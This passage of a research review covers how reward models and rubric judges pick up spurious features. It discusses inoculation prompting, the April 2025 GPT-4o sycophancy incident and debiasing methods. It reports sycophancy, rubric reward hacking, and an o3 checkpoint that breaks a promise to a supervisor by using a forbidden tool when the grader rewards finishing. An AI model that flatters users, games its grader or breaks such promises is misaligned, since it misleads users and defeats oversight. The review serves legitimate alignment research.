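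A related method describes the grader's flaw instead of requesting the behaviour. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge simple sums proposed by a user, and rewarded it to varying degrees for agreeing with wrong ones. Each training prompt stated how easily the grader could be swayed. At test time, the prompt described a grader that could not be swayed at all, a value absent from training. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions and 47.6% after training with shuffled ones, so extra text alone does not explain the improvement. But the method worked in only six of nine runs, and one-digit addition is a very easy task.

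### Closing off the trigger

Several groups have tried to keep the protection and remove the trigger. One approach is to add examples that clarify what the trigger is. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took a small share of training answers that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one and paired them with varied prompts, including some that negated the inoculation sentence. All the other examples kept that sentence. The clean answers show that neither an extra sentence nor similar wording should set off the behaviour.

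Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean answers, which were only 5% of the data, until they made up a quarter of the training run. Across six pairs of traits, the unwanted trait appeared much less often under prompts that did not request it, and the models kept more of the wanted trait than with ordinary inoculation. Bad answers mistakenly sorted as clean made the unwanted trait spread, but clean answers left among the inoculated ones did little harm, so a developer should set aside only answers that are clearly clean. The finished models still misbehaved when a user asked them to.

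Another approach is to use a trigger that users cannot type, such as the extra weights that Riché and colleagues used. These weights also work for traits that no prompt can bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it or a cipher that the model does not yet know. On average over nine experiments, they compared well with inoculation prompts, but the uncertainty was large. When Africa and Holmes tested the basic version of this method on advice about extreme sports, it removed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one.

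Africa and Holmes added an invented word to the model's vocabulary. They first trained the word's meaning on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, then used the word as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before release. When they typed the English request for the sports task into two versions of a Qwen model, 32% of answers were misaligned with the older method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues and 0.1% with the invented word. The approach failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one of three models lost part of the wanted trait. It also hides the unwanted trait without removing it, since the trait came back when Africa and Holmes restored the word.

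## Preference labels for chat assistants

A program can grade a model's answers when they are easy to check, as with a sum or a piece of code. Most requests to a chat assistant have no such check, so developers show human raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses these preferences to train a grader. A rater may have preferred an answer for its accuracy, tone or length, but the dataset records only the choice.

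Human preference labels replaced cruder ways of scoring generated text. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers once rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text, and the generators learned to write clumsy text that scored well. Other researchers introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for games and robots in 2017 and had applied it to summaries by 2020.

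### From votes to rewards

A *reward model* is usually a language model with a new last layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. Developers fit it to the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

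The logistic function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a larger gap moves it closer to 0 or 1. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded votes as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in length, and they prefer the longer one 60% of the time. By the formula, the reward model fits these votes best if it gives the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, units more reward than the shorter one. By the same calculation, a correct answer that raters prefer to an incorrect one 90% of the time gets about 2.2 units more.

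The assistant then trains against the reward model. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the assistant, π_ref is the model before this training, and the KL divergence measures how much the probabilities they give to answers differ. A larger β penalizes moving away from the earlier model more strongly. The assistant that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) times e^(r/β).

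If the earlier model wrote the short and the long answer equally often, an assistant trained with β = 1 would write the long one 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the assistant writes the long answer 98% of the time. If the reward keeps rising with length, the assistant can also earn a higher reward by writing longer answers than any the raters saw.

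Many developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, using β log(π/π_ref) as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. With or without a separate reward model, the assistant can learn an unintended feature of the votes.

### Length and agreement with the user

Length was among the first such features that researchers measured. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied RLHF on web questions, technical questions and conversations, and found that much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. That result also counts against the evaluations, since they too rated the longer answers as better.

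In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied assistants' tendency to agree with users. Assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta wrongly admitted to mistakes, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. To find out whether human preferences encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had a language model label each answer's features in Anthropic's public preference data, then used those features to predict which answers people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. Other things being equal, it raised an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points, or 0.24 units of reward under the Bradley-Terry formula.

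They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with a helpful explanation, it usually scored the truthful answer higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher almost half the time. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects how unhelpful a bare correction is.

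### What later studies found in the votes

In both of those studies, the researchers started with a feature they suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched for features without naming them in advance. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts the numbers representing a text into a short list of active features, many of which a person can describe in words. They then checked which features predicted the votes. Across seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of what an unrestricted model could predict. In *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work on six datasets, five to ten concepts, including "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", accounted for much of the signal.

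Preferences differed between datasets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, which the raters in Anthropic's data disliked. Visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, tended to vote against refusals, often choosing toxic content instead.

Reward models can also favour features more strongly than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Its researchers rewrote answers to contain more of one feature and found that reward models gave the new version the higher score more than 60% of the time. In an existing set of preference data, the five features had a slightly negative average correlation with human votes (−0.12) but a positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). A reward model may differ from the raters in this way because it was trained on other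 people's votes or because it overgeneralised from its training votes.

The direction of a bias also depends on the task. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that ordinary reward models trained on mathematics gave lower scores to longer solutions. Penalizing length across all tasks would have made that bias worse.

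### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

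The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how much the ratings contributed on their own.

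The new model did well in OpenAI's automated pre-release tests and in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured something similar to the thumbs ratings, which was whether users liked the answers. In the same way, a held-out test of cows on grass is unlikely to expose a classifier that relies on the grass.

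### Errors and real preferences

Developers collect votes largely because they cannot define a good answer. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what people use "when there is no right answer", for instance to decide which poem is better or which tone is kinder. If raters prefer a kinder tone, that tone is part of the task. It is less clear why their preference for longer answers, or for answers that agree with them, should be treated differently.

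One test of whether a vote is a mistake is whether the rater would stand by it after learning more. A rater who skims two answers and picks the longer one, mistaking padding for thoroughness, would probably change the vote after a careful reading. A student who picks the longer answer because it spells out every step would keep the vote, but the two votes look identical in the data. A vote for an answer that agrees with the rater's false belief is usually a mistake by this test, because most people who ask a factual question want the true answer, even if they enjoy hearing that they were right.

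Another problem is that the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single reward for everyone. In the example above, each rater might lean slightly towards longer answers, or 60% of raters might always want them and 40% never. The reward is 0.4 units in both cases, and an assistant trained with a small β then writes long answers for everyone. If people do differ, removing length from the reward would not satisfy them either. Learning what each person wants would be better. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions on one dataset by giving each rater separate weights for subjective features.

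Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, reports evidence that sycophancy is partly a real preference. Raters in its data rewarded sycophancy, but pooling all the votes made the effect look more than twice as large as it was. The company's attempts to predict votes from the conversation alone got no higher than about 66% accuracy, which suggests that much of what decides a vote is not in the text.

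People who voted against refusals on LMArena may well have meant their votes, but they don't share the purpose of a developer who wants a safe assistant. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss in general performance. Relabelling overruled the voters, and no analysis of their votes could have justified doing so. Some developers go further and replace votes with written criteria.

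### Separating the factors inside the reward model

Once developers have decided that a feature should not count, they can try to keep it out of the reward. Ye and colleagues do this with a penalty. They counted characters to measure length, used the share of distinct words to measure variety of vocabulary, and had GPT-4o rate other properties, including sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 10. During training, they add the squared correlation between the reward r and each measured feature Φ_j within a batch of answers:

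$$R = \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2$$

A second term requires a wider reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers when they have similar values on the measured features, so the model must learn to use some other difference. The finished model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. However, zero correlation is a questionable target. If thorough answers are both better and longer, rewards that track quality perfectly will correlate with length, and the penalty will push them away from the right scores.

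Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to split the information in an answer before they train the reward. Their method has two stages:

1. An encoder compresses each prompt and answer into two sets of numbers, from which a decoder must be able to reconstruct the text. Training forces the first set to be statistically independent of a measured spurious feature, such as length.
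2. A small reward model learns from the votes using only the first set.

They prove that an ideal version of the first stage recovers exactly the information independent of the measured feature. The main condition is that the feature affects everything in the second set. This approach has a drawback similar to that of the correlation penalty, because anything that varies with length, including thoroughness, goes into the second set.

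Ng and colleagues also use disagreement between raters to deal with spurious features that nobody has measured. If every rater cares about all the intended features, and no spurious feature sways every rater, then the intended features are the ones that all raters share. The proof also assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of features and that raters vary enough in their weights. But if every rater is a little impressed by length, the method will count length as part of quality. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their experiments cover only the case where the spurious feature is measured.

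Yang and colleagues' method needs no list of features or information about individual raters. Their network also splits its representation in two and computes the reward from the first part alone. A penalty on the amount of information in that part discourages unnecessary detail. An *adversary*, a small extra network, is trained to predict the votes from the second part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. A final term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.

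To test this on a sycophantic phrase, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Ng and colleagues ran a similar test with "Yes, you are right." and another with shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size.

| Method and test | Ordinary reward model | With the repair |
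|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues: RewardBench, a general test of reward models | 83.6% | 87.8% |
| Ng and colleagues: agreeing phrase, lowest accuracy as its link to the right answer weakens | 47% | 63% |
| Ng and colleagues: colour and size in reviews, lowest accuracy | 31% | 60% |
| Yang and colleagues: conversations like those in training | 70.6% | 72.3% |
| Yang and colleagues: conversations from other sources | 59.7% | 62.3% |
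| Yang and colleagues: conversations with the added phrase | 59.2% | 70.6% |

The gains are large where the researchers planted a misleading feature and modest on ordinary data. Guessing would score 50% on Ng and colleagues' comparisons, so 63% and 60% are still low, although their models were small and old. On the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, a test in which style can mislead, Ye and colleagues' model scored 46.9%, and the best of the other models they list scored 53.0%.

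In experiments by Yang and colleagues, better reward models led to better assistants. An assistant trained with their method answered 74.0% of maths problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. In conversation, with another language model as the judge, its answers won 54.8% of comparisons against the other assistant's and lost 12.1%, and the rest were ties.

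It is less clear why their method ignores the added phrase. The phrase predicts the votes very well in the training data. The adversary strips the second part of whatever predicts votes, so the phrase should end up in the first part, where the reward model can use it. Nothing in the training objective marks the phrase as unintended. The penalty on information may favour broader features over this one, but that would be an inductive bias of the method, and it might not favour the intended feature in other datasets.

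### Training on ties

Raters often find two answers equally good. A reward model can learn from such ties which differences between answers don't matter, without anyone having to name those differences. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding ties to the training data with a winner chosen at random.

Random labels on equally good answers train the model to score those answers equally, because the logistic function makes the update larger when the label contradicts the model's ranking. Suppose the model scores the longer of two such answers 0.4 units higher. A label favoring the longer answer widens the gap with an update proportional to 1 − σ(0.4), or 0.40, while a label favoring the shorter one narrows it with an update proportional to σ(0.4), or 0.60. Since both labels are equally likely, the gap shrinks on average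 until it reaches zero, where the updates balance. Training on the tie does not change the weights of features on which the two answers match, because those features do not affect the gap.

Moya and colleagues first explain why more votes don't solve the problem. They analyse a simplified model in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes it only slightly. Length can gain weight in this model because winning answers may be longer on average, which rewards length directly. Length may also correlate with quality and so receive some of the credit for it. Both effects depend on the make-up of the data, not its amount, so a larger sample of the same kind gives length the same weight.

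Standard statistical theory implies that if raters voted on quality alone, in exactly the proportions the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, enough votes would bring the weight on length to zero. Real votes are unlikely to be that regular.

In the simplest case, ties reduce the spurious weights to at most this fraction of their former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

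Here α is the share of ordinary votes in the training data, λ measures how much the two answers in an ordinary pair differ in their spurious features, and σ² measures the same for ties (σ here is not the logistic function). If a quarter of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, the fraction is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 37.5%. Ties therefore help most when the two answers are similar in quality but differ greatly in their spurious features.

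The main experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better. Building age, lobby size, number of employees and similar details did not, but they matched the right choice almost perfectly in training. The announcement of the study, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, reports these results:

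| Relation between spurious details and quality in the test | Votes only | With ties that differ little in spurious details | With ties that differ sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| None | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| Reversed | 64% | 77% | 87% |

The models with ties trained on more pairs, but extra data is unlikely to explain the gain because the two sets of ties were the same size and had different effects. In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25% as the number of votes rose from 2,000 to 128,000. It reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

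Some ties are much more useful than others. If a model already gives both answers the same reward, the tie's opposing updates cancel and training on it changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on the votes first, then select the ties where the model's rewards for the two answers differ most. With 500 ties selected this way, accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test, the scores were 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

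Developers who know which feature is misleading can correct for it more strongly by training on pairs in which the answer with more of that feature loses. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, such training reduced reward models' disagreement with human judgements from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie against the favoured style and weights these labels to cancel that style's average advantage in the votes. Too many of these pairs can overcorrect, making a model penalise a feature it should ignore. Randomly labelled ties stop having an effect once the model gives the feature zero weight. They can also reduce the weight of features that nobody has thought of, provided the tied answers differ in them.

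Ties can also do harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to standard DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Performance did not drop when they replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with versions that treat a tie as a third possible outcome. Moya and colleagues found no such drop with hotel data, but their data were synthetic and the tied options were known to be nearly equal in quality.

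With real answers, somebody has to judge whether two are equally good. The announcement suggests letting raters declare a tie. Some companies apparently already do this, but then discard the tied pairs. Another option is to have a model change an answer in many ways without affecting its quality, and then have people or other models check the result. The method inherits the judges' mistakes. If a confident tone misleads them, they may rate a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one as equally good, and training on that pair will push the model to reward both equally.

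## Written rubrics as the training reward

Unlike preference votes, a rubric states the criteria for a good answer in writing before training starts. A second language model, the *judge*, reads each answer that the model in training produces and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer and w_j is the weight of criterion j. c_j is 1 if the judge decides that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They word each pitfall as a mistake that the answer avoids, so an answer earns the weight by not making that mistake.

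Suppose someone has just burned a hand on a hot pan and asks what to do. A short answer recommends cool running water for 20 minutes, and a doctor if the burn is larger than the hand. A longer answer gives the same advice, suggests a painkiller, and then recommends spreading butter on the burn, which is harmful. An invented rubric with one criterion of each kind scores them as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
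|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: recommends cool running water | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Important: explains when to see a doctor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Optional: suggests a painkiller | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall: avoids home remedies such as butter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reward (total divided by 2.9) | | 0.90 | 0.69 |

A hurried rater might have voted for the longer answer. The rubric ranks the answers correctly only because its writer thought to include the last criterion, which concerns butter. Without it, the short answer would score 0.85 and the long one 1.

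### Question-specific rubrics and single scores

Experts would need a long time to write a rubric for every training question, so Gunjal and colleagues used language models. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions, both working from a reference answer to each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, using GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers against the rubrics.

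In the simplest baseline, the same judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 10 without any criteria. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench favours models trained on rubrics because it also uses rubrics to score answers. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but does not have this problem.

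In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10, instead of checking each criterion separately and having a formula add up the results. Gunjal and colleagues call this "implicit" aggregation, but the task is still specified explicitly because the criteria are written down. The judge decides only how to weigh them. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but harder to tune.

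A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the gains came from. All its rubric methods let the judge decide how much weight to give each criterion.

| What the judge receives besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
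| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added twelve. A rubric therefore helps partly by giving the judge information about the right answer.

This may also explain why generic rubrics did worse. Gunjal and colleagues tried using the same list of criteria for every question, such as being concise and containing correct information. They conclude that such a list misses what a particular question requires and the common mistakes in answering it. In the burned hand example, a judge given the criterion "contains correct information" must still work out whether butter is safe, as it must when giving a score from 1 to 10.

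### Recovering rubrics from votes

Developers who already have preference votes can look for the criteria behind them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, do this with a procedure called Auto-Rubric, which doesn't change any model's weights:

1. A language model reads two answers and the vote, then writes criteria that would explain why the winner is better.
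2. A judge compares the answers using these criteria. If it picks the loser, the model revises the criteria, up to a fixed number of attempts.
3. The criteria from many pairs go into a pool, and a program selects a small, varied set.
4. A language model arranges the selected criteria under a few broad headings.

For the third step, the program represents each criterion as a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then adds whichever criterion most increases the *coding rate* of the set R:

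$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2} \log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|} E_R^\top E_R\right)$$

The columns of E_R are the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how small a difference counts. With vectors of length 1 and ε = 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.35. Adding a second criterion with the same meaning leaves the rate at 0.35, while adding one whose vector is at right angles to the first raises it to 0.41. The program stops when no remaining criterion would raise the rate enough.

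The set of criteria settled after 70 votes, with about 60 candidates under five headings. Using this rubric, Qwen3-8B picked the better answer 80.91% of the time on RewardBench2, a test of reward models, compared with 78.20% for a reward model built on Qwen3-8B with 26 million votes. But Qwen3-8B already got roughly three quarters of the comparisons right without a rubric. The 70 votes probably only had to show which of its existing standards to apply, much as a small balanced set of Waterbirds pictures was enough to retrain a network's last layer.

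*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the procedure to image generation and editing. Its rubrics raised three judges' agreement with human votes by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. Training an image generator with such a judge raised the generator's score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, from 0.66 to 0.80.

A rubric can also make a judge worse. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two models to compare answers, then gave them rubrics that the models' original versions had written. Average accuracy on four tests fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for Tulu3-8B and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for Qwen3-8B. To see whether rubric quality explained these results, they had GPT-5 rate several rubrics for each of 300 hard comparisons.

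| Rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The ratings partly reflected how well a rubric separated the better answer from the worse one, which explains some of this difference. Still, bad rubrics led both judges to reject answers they would otherwise have chosen correctly. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained one model to write rubrics that move a judge towards the recorded vote, and another to judge without the rubric when it seems misleading. This raised average accuracy to 58.3% and 78.5%.

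All these methods treat the vote as the right answer, so their rubrics can inherit the voters' biases. If raters tend to choose longer answers, "covers the topic thoroughly" will pass Auto-Rubric's check on many pairs, whether or not the extra length was useful. Selecting for variety doesn't help, because a biased criterion can be as distinctive as a sound one. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes its check as a "weak safeguard" against the quirks of the model that writes the criteria, but the check cannot catch the voters' biases. Testing the finished rubric against more human votes would not reveal a bias that both sets of voters share.

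However, people can read a rubric and delete a criterion, which they cannot do with a reward model's weights. This review works best when each criterion plainly describes what it rewards. A reviewer would probably question "uses headers and several paragraphs" but might well approve "is comprehensive", even if the two reward the same answers.

### How models game rubrics

Training against a rubric can go wrong because the judge gives credit for criteria that an answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus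 4.6) graded the same answers but was not used in training.

Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The weak judge's rewards kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

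The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as mentioning cool water when the criterion required cool water for 20 minutes. They also inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted statements that were only on the same topic as the criterion. The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues also mention earlier work in which models misled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

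A judge may also have preferences unrelated to the criteria. Because several such biases usually act at once, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases. They could then observe when a model in training began to exploit each bias, and test an agent that looks for that moment in the training logs.

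A strong judge did not solve the second problem. The panel compared medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without them it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had become much longer and contained more false claims.

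The likely reason is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. By weight, 90.2% of the criteria rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. A model can also meet many of the first kind without serving their purpose, for instance by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer. Rubrics rarely explain what a disclaimer is for, whereas some model specs explain the values behind their rules.

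This evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and did not change the mix of criteria to see whether the answers improved. The panel also consists of language models, which have their own biases, but the best-known one, a bias towards length, would have favoured the trained model's longer answers. The finding casts some doubt on the 31% gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported, because they used the same weak judge and because even in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, 76.1% of the weight is on criteria that reward including something.

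### Repairing rubrics and stopping early

Adding more pitfall criteria to a rubric may not help. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all of them from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer about burns than all the bad advice it might contain.

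*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the model cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list. This may discourage the model from exploiting individual criteria, but it cannot add criteria missing from the original rubric.

Developers can also stop training before the damage grows. With the weak judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The judge's rewards did not reveal this decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that can be calculated without an outside panel. They collected the model's answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability the same model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to write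 such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. It can show that the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

### Learning to follow the grader

A model that games a rubric may have learned only that adding disclaimers raises its score. Or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. For example, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers cheating on a software test and decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

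Such a model looks the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created disambiguating cases. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers preferred the opposite. Other copies trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often the model then shows a behaviour f, the influence of the grader G relative to another party D is

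$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(G \text{ wants } f,\, D \text{ does not}) - \operatorname{logit} R(D \text{ wants } f,\, G \text{ does not}),$$

where logit R = ln(R/(1−R)). A positive value means that the grader has more influence. The swap matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. The researchers put the preferences in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

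They applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with Δ calculated from the two rates.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Δ |
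|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. The early version became more honest after seeing either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length.

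The same trend appeared in trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gained influence during training relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while the balance among those three changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Training a model to cheat for reward also raised the grader's average influence on one style choice, from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

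The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported trying the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and not finding the effect. The o3 documents also described automatic code graders, so the o3 study is only indirect evidence about training with rubrics.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. If all of them come from one task, a trick that works only on that task can be practised in every update. If they are split evenly across 100 tasks,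 each such trick can be practised in only 100 updates, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000. This assumes that a model that learns to work out what the grader rewards on one task also does so on the others. In a simpler toy model, *Physics of RL* finds that with enough variety, reward-seeking can prevail even when it is very rare at the start.

Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of training tasks would remove reward-seeking, because the grader's judgement determines the reward on every training example. A model that predicts this judgement correctly is therefore never penalised for doing so. By contrast, varied examples can rule out a spurious feature such as the grass behind a cow.

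## Model specs: the cheese experiment and Claude's constitution

A rubric covers one question or one kind of question. Developers of chat assistants also have to specify how a model should behave in situations no rubric covers, so they write a *model spec*. OpenAI's Model Spec covers many topics, including conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty and style. Anthropic calls its spec for the Claude models a constitution. It relies less on explicit rules than OpenAI's and puts more weight on explaining values, on the theory that explaining the reason for a rule helps a model decide what to do where no rule applies.

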